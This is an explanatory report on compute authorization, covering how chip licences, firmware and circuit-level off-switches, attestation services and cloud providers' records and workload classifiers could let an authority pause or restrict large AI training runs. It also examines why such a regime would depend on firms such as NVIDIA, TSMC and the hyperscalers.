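# Chip makers and cloud operators as indispensable implementers of compute authorization

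## What is compute authorization, and why would it need private firms?

Compute authorization is a rule that allows large-scale AI computing only with permission that can expire or that an official can withhold. "Compute" means processing power, the number of calculations a set of machines can perform. Training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data, takes a great deal of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

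People who propose such a rule usually start from the fact that a finished AI model is a set of files, which anyone who obtains them can copy. The machines that train it are expensive and bulky, they use a lot of electricity, and only a handful of companies can make them. A government that wanted to slow or stop the most dangerous AI projects could therefore try to control the machines. It would need an authorizing body, the national or international institution that grants or withholds permission, and implementers, the firms that build, run, update or certify whatever enforces that permission. Those firms would mostly be private companies with a large stake in the outcome, and the body's dependence on them might give them a say in its decisions.

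### Chips, data centres and signatures

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally made for video games. Google's TPU is another. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often suggest closer scrutiny of training runs starting at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of 2022, would need 10^10 seconds, or more than three hundred years, to complete such a run. A hundred thousand of these chips could do it in a little over a day if they all ran at full speed, which in practice they never do. Leading models are therefore trained in data centres, which have the power supply, cooling and fast network links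 that let thousands of chips work on one computation.

Different companies design, make and operate the chips. NVIDIA designs its GPUs but owns no factory to make them. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) put its share of the GPU market at over 80 percent. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes NVIDIA's GPUs and chips for many of its rivals. Many of the chips go to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some of the capacity themselves and rent out the rest. Smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds. AI developers often own few of the chips they use to train their models.

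These chips all run firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its speed and its links to other chips. Makers protect firmware with digital signatures, and almost every compute authorization scheme relies on signatures too. The signer has two linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. A standard formula turns a message and the signing key into a signature, which is a string of digits. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signing key.

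A chip maker builds a public key, or a fingerprint of one, into each chip during manufacture. Engineers call this part of the chip the root of trust because all the chip's other security checks depend on it. When the chip starts, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. This check is meant to keep out hackers, but it would also prevent a government regulator from installing its own firmware on an NVIDIA GPU unless NVIDIA signed the firmware or handed over its signing key.

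Attestation uses the same mathematics to send information out of the chip. The chip holds a signing key, which it uses to sign a short statement of its identity and the software it runs. An outsider can check the signature, but this proves only that a particular key produced it. A certificate from the maker connects that key to a genuine chip, so the outsider must trust the maker. An operating licence sends information to the chip. The authorizing body signs a time-limited permission, which the chip checks, and without a valid one the chip slows down or stops. Such features are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, the term used in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. They also include location verification, which checks where a chip is.

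### One weekly signature for all machines

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed one of the simplest designs in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay originally titled "d/acc: one year later". He asked what regulation he would support if the risks of AI were extremely high and superintelligence might be only five years away. He generally distrusts central control, and his first answer was legal liability for harm. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would choose a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. The purpose is to gain time, and he reckons that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, in a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik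 Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*.

The essay also sketches a way to build this into hardware. Manufacturers would add a trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware. Each week, the chip would check for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The hardware would need all three signatures to keep running, so any one body could halt it by not signing. Consumer machines would be exempt. Buterin counts the inconvenience of getting weekly signatures as an advantage, since it would discourage anyone from extending the requirement to laptops.

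One set of signatures would work on every device because the signed message would not name a device. It might simply authorize AI hardware to run until next Monday. Every trusted chip would check the signatures against the same three public keys, so signatures valid on one chip would be valid on all of them. If the three bodies wanted to keep one army's data centre running through a pause, they would have to send it the signatures in secret, and a single leak would let the rest of the world's AI hardware run again. As an optional safeguard, Buterin suggests that the chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls, so that secret signatures would not work.

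He prefers this to a legal order because he thinks safety laws exempt the military and its close contractors by default, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. A target of 90 to 99 percent, rather than the 100 percent a total ban would need, also avoids putting spy chips in home computers and pressuring small countries that do not want to take part.

The all-or-nothing signature would make it very hard to grant exemptions once the hardware is in use. It would do less to prevent them earlier, when somebody has to decide which products count as industrial-scale and must carry the trusted chip. A product just below the line would keep running during a pause, and the companies that design the products would know better than anyone how to stay below that line.

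One critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, which relayed the exchange in translation, Buterin granted that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause. He argued that the important decisions would come before the dangerous period, and that a party that wanted to defect would need months of preparation to manufacture new hardware, rather than being able to secretly flip a few switches. That is a fair point about chip users, but it is weaker for chip makers, who can manufacture new hardware and whose cooperation the plan assumes. Buterin has kept to the idea. When US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that it would be better to build a pause button for later than to slow AI now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

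### Licences for individual chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues, most of them independent researchers and one from the campaign group PauseAI, propose a global regime called the Compute Pause Button. Under one of its main mechanisms, a treaty body or national regulator would license each chip to perform a set number of calculations. Firmware or circuits in the chip would count them, and once the chip reached its limit it would shut down or slow severely until its operator obtained a new licence. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it to chips moved to a prohibited country or belonging to a blacklisted user, and in an emergency it could refuse everyone. Licences can be delivered on a physical medium, so the method would work even in a data centre with no internet connection.

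The plan gives much of the work to companies. Chip makers would register every powerful chip at manufacture and report how many they made and sold. Cloud companies would verify the identity and purpose of customers who want computing power above a threshold, log what those customers do, and turn away anyone they could not verify. The governing body would set the thresholds, certify hardware designs and oversee the approval of firmware updates, but it would make no hardware and write little of the firmware.

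The timetable depends on how much protection the body wants. Al Ramiah and colleagues use an estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year, because updates could bring it to chips already in service, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Sealed modules that monitor everything a chip does would be much harder to defeat but would need several years of research. As a precedent for licensing, they cite Intel's On Demand service, which activates features of some Xeon processors after sale. They add that makers would have to include a similar capability in future AI chips, probably under a legal mandate. Intel's service shows that a maker can withhold functions of a chip it has already sold. But Intel did this in its own product for commercial reasons, and letting a public body decide whether a chip runs would go further.

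A national version may soon come before the US Congress. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a bill the following year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a chip could connect only after a check that its licence was valid. Reuters reported an earlier plan of his under which regulators would write rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors and Congress has not passed, concerns only where chips are.

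Foster wants to make smuggled chips useless, above all in China. That aim is narrower than a worldwide pause, but the mechanism would be much the same. If the licences expired and officials could decline to renew them, a system built to counter smuggling could also slow AI projects at home.

### Export control as the nearest working system

No government or international organisation issues permissions that the world's AI chips need to keep working, and in 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues described the infrastructure behind AI as largely unregulated. The closest existing system is US export control, which requires companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security before shipping certain advanced chips to certain countries.

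That permission matters to the companies. In July 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on Chinese state television that Washington had cleared the way for sales of the H20, one of NVIDIA's AI chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had assured the company it would grant the licences. That December, Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’* that President Trump would let NVIDIA sell a more advanced chip to selected buyers in China.

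An export licence, however, is permission to sell, and it has the most force before the chip leaves the seller. Afterwards the bureau cannot switch the chip off, even if the buyer breaks the conditions or passes it on. Enforcement then depends on investigators who follow shipments through many companies and countries. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the bureau is so short of resources that a crackdown on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Under an operating licence, a smuggled chip would stop working when its permission ran out, but the authority would need the maker's help for as long as the chip was in use. Location checks already involve the maker to some extent after the sale. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that NVIDIA itself imposed them on foreign cloud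 companies on 30 November 2026.

Buterin objects to export control for a different reason. He thinks it reflects trust in one's own side and distrust of the other, and he would rather limit everyone equally and seek real cooperation. That would make the authorizing body international, and therefore further removed from the firms, which answer to national laws.

### The argument in four steps

The argument about implementers is meant to hold even if the officials of the authorizing body are honest, independent and expert. It therefore differs from much of the worry about companies and their regulators, which concerns officials who are too close to an industry or understand it too poorly to resist it.

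1. **The body can decide, but it cannot execute.** It can set a threshold or refuse a licence. It cannot sign NVIDIA's firmware, add a circuit to a chip or run the access controls of a Microsoft data centre. This is a fact about public agencies and AI chips as they stand. For a future body it is a prediction, because a government could hire engineers and demand keys of its own.

2. **Few firms can execute.** This is a fact about the present market. NVIDIA designs most of the GPUs in question, TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and a few hyperscalers operate a large share of the machines. Within each product the choice is narrower still, since normally only the maker can sign its firmware.

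3. **Replacing the firms is slow.** This is largely a fact. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the tools and components for making advanced chips as highly concentrated and difficult to replicate. Exactly how slow it would be is a forecast. The estimate of one year for licensing through firmware, for instance, makes sense only if the maker is willing to sign the update.

4. **The firms can therefore bargain over the rules, their timing and their exemptions.** This is a prediction. A chip maker could call a rule technically impossible when few outsiders were able to show otherwise, or could explain that the design of its next chip was too far along to change. A cloud company could offer quick compliance in return for lighter treatment of its largest customers. The first three steps make such bargaining possible without making it certain to succeed. A firm that needs export licences from the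 same government has a good deal to lose by holding out, and a rival may offer to do the work sooner.

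## What would chip makers have to build, update and vouch for?

To issue an operating licence, the authorizing body only has to decide who may compute and sign a short message. The message has no effect unless someone has designed and manufactured a chip that stops without it, put the right keys inside and written firmware that can read the message. Someone must then keep that firmware secure for as long as the chip is in use. Chip makers already do much of this work for their own purposes, and NVIDIA's data-centre chips contain many of the parts that a licence would need.

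### What the chips already contain

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses cryptographic keys into each H100, its 2022 data-centre GPU, to anchor the chip's root of trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), University of Chester computer scientist Ansari describes two features that depend on these keys. Secure boot loads firmware only if it carries a valid signature, and attestation lets an outsider check what the chip is running. The H100 also has performance counters that record its floating-point operations, memory use, power consumption and traffic to other chips. Ansari notes that these counters exist for debugging and would do little to resist tampering by a dishonest owner.

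Other makers have similar features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names AMD, Apple and Intel alongside NVIDIA. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorized applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

The H100 has no function that makes its operation depend on an external licence, and it lacks the protection to enforce such a rule against its owner. NVIDIA built the chip's security features for cloud data centres, where several customers may share a machine, and these features do little against an attacker who can work on the chip in a laboratory. CNAS expects that the missing functions could be added with moderate effort and considers physical protection harder.

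### A licence delivered by firmware

Researchers at CNAS and at RAND, another US research organisation, developed offline licensing, which lets a chip receive its licence without an internet connection. In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a GPU falls to 1 percent of its computing performance when its licence expires.

A very large cluster is still useful at 1 percent of its speed. A hundred thousand H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations in a little over a day at full speed, or in about 116 days at 1 percent. A regulator who wanted to prevent such a run rather than delay it would have to choose a lower percentage.

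The RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, as did Al Ramiah and colleagues. Intel also built an attestation service for it, which confirms that the licensing hardware is genuine and checks its firmware. Intel therefore makes the chip, issues the licence and verifies the result. Under offline licensing, a public body would issue the licence, while the chip maker would still make the chip and verify the result.

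Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a maker could send to existing chips as an update. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It passes through these steps:

1. The regulator signs the licence with its signing key, and the chip's owner loads it.
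2. When the chip starts, it checks its own firmware and then looks in its memory for a licence.
3. It accepts the licence only if the signature is valid, the licence names this chip, and the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

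Petrie gives an example licence of 10^15 clock cycles. The licence would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip.

In this design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and only the maker's signature protects that key from alteration. The maker could therefore bypass the regulator's licences by issuing new firmware with a different key or no licence check, and the chips would load it. A law could forbid this, and attestation might reveal it afterwards, but the regulator would have no technical means of preventing it.

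The chip's design can also limit how short licences can be. To stop an owner from using a licence twice, the chip can record each used licence in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, tiny links that the chip alters permanently, and guesses that tens or hundreds may be free. If each licence takes one fuse and a chip serves for five years, a hundred spare fuses would allow a new licence every 18 days, and twenty would allow one every three months. Longer licences let a chip run for longer after the body decides to stop it. Public documents on the H100 do not reveal how many fuses are free, so the body would have to ask NVIDIA. Petrie also offers an alternative that needs no such record, in which the chip sends a fresh random request each time, but this makes the system more complex.

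Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment within a year in the best case. The estimate is rough because it depends on non-public details of the chips. One reason for optimism is that NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs in 2021. That was probably harder than adding a licence check, because the chip had to tell mining from other work, while a licence check only has to switch the chip on or off.

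Owners of existing chips would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring this by law or, failing that, making it a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. Chip makers grant the warranties, so the warranty condition would also need their help.

### Thousands of checks in the circuits

A firmware check can fail at a single point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits instead. Each "security block" would do a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and would stop doing it when its allowance ran out.

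The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. To refill it, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip sends the nonce to the authorizing body, probably through the owner. The body signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, increases its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it permits.

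Most of the block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that comes to 36,000, and Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 to include the rest. The share of the chip follows:

- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors.
- An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would make up 0.5 percent of it.
- NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has 336 billion according to Wccftech, which brings the share down to about 0.12 percent.

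Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. But even blocks ten times as large would take up only 5 percent of an H100, or 1.2 percent of a Rubin GPU, so chip space is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

The design work is a bigger obstacle. Chip designers routinely buy ready-made circuits from other companies, so a security firm or a public laboratory could design the block. But the GPU's designer would have to fit it into the chip, because that company knows which functions the blocks should control and where they can go without slowing everything else. An auditor would need the chip's complete layout to confirm that the blocks covered every useful path through it. Petrie acknowledges that the plan needs substantial work from the leading designers, that it could complicate their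 layouts, and that a faulty block might stop a lawful customer's chip.

When the body's public key is built into the wiring, the maker cannot replace it later through a firmware update. This removes the weakness of the firmware licence, but the body cannot replace the key either. If it lost the matching signing key, every chip would eventually stop working permanently, and if a thief copied the signing key, the body could not cancel it on chips already in use. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The design requires more work from the maker before the chip is sold and less afterwards.

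### Factories and keys

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain as concentrated in NVIDIA, TSMC, ASML and a few other makers of chipmaking equipment. NVIDIA's share of over 80 percent is for GPUs only and excludes chips such as Google's TPU. A rule that also covered those chips would need separate engineering work from each designer. According to Ansari, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufactured the most advanced processors as of 2023, and TSMC dominated production. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make even the somewhat older generations.

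The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that while foreign companies lead in fabrication, the US military must choose between a fully trusted chip and the most advanced one. An authorizing body with a fraction of the Pentagon's budget would be unlikely to do better by building its own factory. It could instead ask Samsung or Intel to manufacture a chip designed for TSMC's process, but much of a chip's physical layout depends on the process used to make it, so the designer could not simply send them the same plans.

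After fabrication, a packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. Petrie suggests placing some security blocks inside the memory stacks, where they would be hard to reach. That would make the memory manufacturers implementers too. Petrie would have auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits to check that nobody altered the design during production.

The maker also has to install the keys before the chip leaves the factory. Each chip needs an identity that is very difficult to change and, for attestation, its own signing key, whose public half the maker keeps on record. A public body could have its own staff supervise this in the factory, but it could not do so later, because an attestation is convincing only if the verifier knows that the key went into a genuine chip under controlled conditions.

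### Renewal

Licence renewal would be the easiest task for the authorizing body to take over. Petrie argues that chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest and might avoid refusals that would bring bad publicity. Owners could instead apply to the regulator by email or through a web portal, listing the identities of their chips. The regulator would check that each owner was entitled to use the chips and sign the licences. Petrie would still let makers deliver the approved licences from their existing servers, to spare the regulator that technical work.

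The embedded design would add to that burden. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block needed two licences a day, the body would sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can do this, but the service would have to be very reliable, because a long outage would also stop lawful users. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. If the body hired a large cloud company to run the signing service, that company would become another implementer.

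Some operators keep their most sensitive machines off the internet and would object to sending anything out. They might reasonably ask how anyone could be sure that the nonces, which look like random numbers, contained no secrets. Petrie puts the nonces from one chip at roughly 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, and every chip in the building would send that much at each renewal.

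Before issuing more licences, the body might also want evidence that an owner had used its earlier ones, since a stockpile would let the owner keep running its chips through a pause. Petrie has in mind attestation, which currently depends on the maker.

### Who checks the attestations?

Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA describe three online services that NVIDIA runs to verify its GPUs. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service receives a signed report from a GPU. It fetches reference values from a second service; these are the fingerprints that genuine firmware should produce. It uses the third service to check that the relevant certificates are still valid, then compares the report with the reference values. If everything matches, NVIDIA sends the customer a signed result that other software can check.

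NVIDIA decides what counts as a match, signs the reference values and stores them outside the customer's premises. It also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU it checks, information that a regulator tracking chips would want.

A customer can use another company's verifier, but it may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service checks processors and GPUs together, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is down (Intel, 2026). Intel also offers a local verifier, which does the comparison itself but still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Trustee, an open-source verifier, uses NVIDIA's service by default when a customer follows NVIDIA's instructions. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents the company's own cloud as the safest choice.

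A competent public agency could probably write software within months to compare a report with reference values. It would still need NVIDIA to tell it which values belonged to genuine firmware and to supply new ones after each release. A law could require NVIDIA to provide them. The agency would then have its own verifier, but unless it could inspect the firmware, it would be relying on NVIDIA's judgement about what was safe to run.

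NVIDIA's terms also limit the research version of the service to internal testing and research, and customers may not use the results to help develop a competing product without written approval. Intel warns that NVIDIA does not guarantee the service will be available to users who have not supplied an NVIDIA key. These are ordinary commercial terms, and a government could negotiate better ones, but it would be negotiating with a company it was supposed to regulate.

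### From one GPU to a rack

Leading models need thousands of chips working together, so a check on one GPU at a time has limited value. NVIDIA developed its attestation for confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. NVIDIA supports the full mode for a single GPU on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A later variant covers eight GPUs and the four switches between them, but NVIDIA left the links between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The next generation, Blackwell, supports the full mode across several GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 2026 add its B300 servers.

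The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack as one machine. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. It entered production in 2026, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for all three generations. Ansari, repeating an earlier source, says that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work spread over several of them, but that is now out of date.

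A training cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,390 such racks. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking them all would take 12,500 requests. At a conference in June, the NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described problems that remain unsolved even within a rack: companies implement attestation inconsistently, the standards for attestation policy have gaps, and it is difficult to prove that separately attested parts belong to the same system.

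The slowdown from confidential computing should not be a serious objection. NVIDIA found that turning it on reduced the throughput of a B300 server running a large language model by 1 to 7.5 percent. But that test measured a trained model answering requests, and the loss could be different when training across thousands of chips.

Attestation can establish that a GPU is genuine, that its firmware is approved and that the protected mode is on. The larger limitation is that it does not establish what the customer is computing. Ansari says that using these protected modes to verify a training run needs further research.

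### Repairs and the end of support

Chip makers normally find and fix the faults in their firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* advises owners of Hopper servers to use firmware version 1.7.0 for the eight-GPU mode because version 1.6.0 could cause a GPU to drop out during start-up. It adds that downgrading from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported.

Chips must be unable to return to old firmware for licensing to work. If one signed release contained a flaw, an owner who never updated could exploit it indefinitely. Petrie would have each chip store a minimum version number that can only rise, so that it rejects older firmware after an update. CNAS describes a hardened security module that would also block the chip from operating without current firmware, so the owner would have to install the repair. Regulation would then depend partly on the maker's release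 schedule. The authorizing body could order a repair by a set date, but NVIDIA's engineers would have to understand the fault, write the correction and sign it.

Updates can't repair a flaw in a chip's wiring. Ansari notes that if cryptographers abandon a method built into hardware, somebody has to replace the hardware. Petrie would reduce this risk by putting several kinds of block on each chip, some using different cryptographic methods and others using none.

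A maker can also end support. In April 2025, Intel shut down its original attestation service for SGX, a protected mode on its processors. It had announced the date in advance and told customers to move to newer methods, which it provided, so this was not an abuse of its position. But Intel set the date, and every operator who relied on the service had to meet it. Intel is now making a smaller change at Trust Authority, where it is withdrawing the older format for single-GPU requests and urging customers to switch as soon as possible.

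If NVIDIA stopped issuing repairs for an old chip, a public body that licenses chips would have to either let owners run it with known flaws or refuse to license a machine that still worked. Retiring a chip is simpler, because it stops working without a new licence and the owner can destroy it and have it removed from a registry, perhaps after an inspection.

### How long would a replacement take?

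The time estimates for the circuits and firmware come from published sources. The other entries in this table are inferred from what each job involves, using NVIDIA's GPUs as the example.

| Stage | Who can do it now | Who else could | Time for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | NVIDIA | Another firm could design the licence circuit; a rival could offer a different chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, according to CNAS |
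| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC and its partners | Samsung or Intel, with a reworked design | Probably years |
| Setting of keys | NVIDIA and its contractors | A public body with staff in the factory | One chip generation; too late for chips already sold |
| Signed firmware and repairs | NVIDIA | Any skilled team that had NVIDIA's code and signing key | About 6 months for a first robust version, according to Petrie; no route without the key |
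| Renewal | Nobody yet | The authorizing body | Months |
| Attestation | NVIDIA | Intel or a public body, with NVIDIA's reference values | Months with NVIDIA's help |
| Retirement | The owner; NVIDIA ends support | A public registry and inspectors | Months |

The signing key affects these times most, because hiring people to maintain the firmware would help a government only if it had the key. Even then, the new staff would need a while to learn the code.

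The estimate of 18 months to 4 years assumes what CNAS calls "involved technical effort" from leading firms. Ansari adds four years for enough chips to have the mechanism, making the total five and a half to eight years. If the firms began in January 2027, the system would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

Older chips' share of total computing power might shrink quickly over the last four years. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, the older chips would make up about a fifth of the total after two years and less than 4 percent after four. But unless their owners retired them, they would still provide as much unlicensed computing power as they did when the first licensed chip went on sale. A firmware update could reach some of them, which is a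 strong reason to want one even if its protection is weak.

Ansari surveyed the literature up to 2026 and rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. Cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer. Chip registries, software location checks and attestation based on existing commercial features need engineering but no basic research. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences still require research and development. Joint approval of a training run by several parties, which is similar to Buterin's plan for three international signatures, is speculative. The mathematics is familiar, but open questions include who should sign and what happens when a signatory does not respond. The ratings reflect only published information, so NVIDIA may be further along than they suggest. Policy designs continue to depend on mechanisms that have not yet been built. *Resourced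 Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), for instance, relies on a signed compute licence to carry out public decisions about AI agents.

Ansari also warns that governments may lose the ability to reach nearly all advanced chips through a few companies. Few companies can make these chips now, but China is investing heavily to change that. Experts disagree about how far behind Chinese manufacturers are. If production spread, an authorizing body would depend less on NVIDIA and TSMC, but it would have to bring in more firms and governments before a licence covered most of the world's chips.

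O'Gara and colleagues therefore want research to start well before anyone needs the mechanisms. Chip makers would need a reason to take part that early. CNAS expects the firms to do most of the development and proposes to reward them with access to markets. The US Commerce Department would promise to leave some countries free of export controls, or to relax its policy towards lower-risk customers in China, if a company built certain security features. This would cost the public no money. The government would also be offering to change its rules in exchange for the engineering before any company had threatened to withhold it.

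## What can cloud operators see and stop that a regulator cannot?

The company that runs a data centre knows much more about how its chips are used than the chip maker, which knows little after the sale. It has a contract with the chip's users, records their hours for billing, and can end the rental from its own control software. It could refuse to host a training run today, without a new kind of chip.

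*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares them to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block illicit payments. Its term "compute providers" covers hyperscalers and neoclouds, as well as companies such as Meta that run data centres mainly for their own projects.

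### Four roles

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As a securer, a provider guards its buildings and networks against theft of customers' models. As a record keeper, it stores how much computing power each customer used. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends a customer's access.

Cloud providers already keep records and close accounts, so Heim and colleagues rate both as highly feasible. They think the usual security measures would stop an opportunistic thief but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. A provider can shut a customer out entirely, but it would have to look at the customer's code or data to shut down one particular AI model.

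Record keeping and verification depend on what the provider can observe. Heim and colleagues drew up an inventory from companies' privacy policies and from conversations with large and small providers:

| Data | What it reveals | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting, and from where | Yes | Much of it |
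| Chips requested and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and on what kind of job | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of the chips and memory in each machine | How hard the chips are working | Some did | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
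| Code, training data and settings | What exactly the customer is doing | No | Not applicable |

A regulator could order providers to hand over most of these records. The EU already makes data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report figures such as energy use and data traffic. But those figures cover a whole building over a year, and a large training run can finish in three months. The provider can monitor one customer's machines while they run and cut off that customer's access remotely.

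### How to recognise a training run without reading the data

The bill alone sets an upper limit on what a customer has done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. Suppose a government wants to know about every training run of more than 10^26 operations, and a customer rents H100s that achieve 34 percent of their rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second:

- Each chip performs 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second.
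- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (3.4 × 10^14), or about 290 billion chip-seconds. That is 82 million chip-hours.
- To finish in 90 days, the customer needs about 38,000 chips.

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 chips, but very few customers would come close to either number. A provider could identify those few from its billing system and ignore everyone else.

The bill does not show how the customer used the chips. The same 82 million chip-hours could have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or answered questions from the public. Answering questions with a finished model, called inference, leaves different physical traces from training. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests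 arrive at random. A large training run also keeps its chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the internet.

Training on a passage of text takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it, because training adds a step. After the model makes a prediction, the training process works backwards through the calculation to find how to correct the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction.

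A provider can measure all this without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues suggest that it ask large customers to declare what they are doing, run an automatic classifier on the measurements, and investigate when the result is uncertain or doesn't match the declaration. When customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they control all the software, the provider sees less of what happens inside each machine but still controls the network.

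### What the 95 percent result measured

Heim and colleagues support their case with a result from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022). Across ten AI model architectures, or basic designs, the best classifiers identified the model in more than 95 percent of cases from recordings of each GPU's activity, memory use, temperature and power draw. The recordings came from a cluster at MIT, where Tang, Chen and colleagues had run 3,430 jobs and labelled each one by hand for *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022).

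All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the classifier was learning to tell one model from another, not training from inference. The researchers had also started the jobs themselves, on an older type of GPU, and had no reason to disguise them. The result may somewhat overstate how well the classifier tells models apart, because many jobs ran on several GPUs and Weiss and colleagues split the 19,481 recordings at random into a training set and a test set, so recordings of one job could end up in both.

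Heim and colleagues acknowledge that real data centres have more varied software and hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate might be too high. If a provider screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of which broke a rule, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would lead it to investigate about 50 innocent customers to catch nine or ten guilty ones.

### Customers who try to hide

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists workload classification that resists cheating as an unsolved problem. Rahman and Tajdari have since made progress on it in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, took readings once a second, and spent five rounds alternately disguising training jobs and improving the classifier. The classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy overall, but its accuracy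 fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before.

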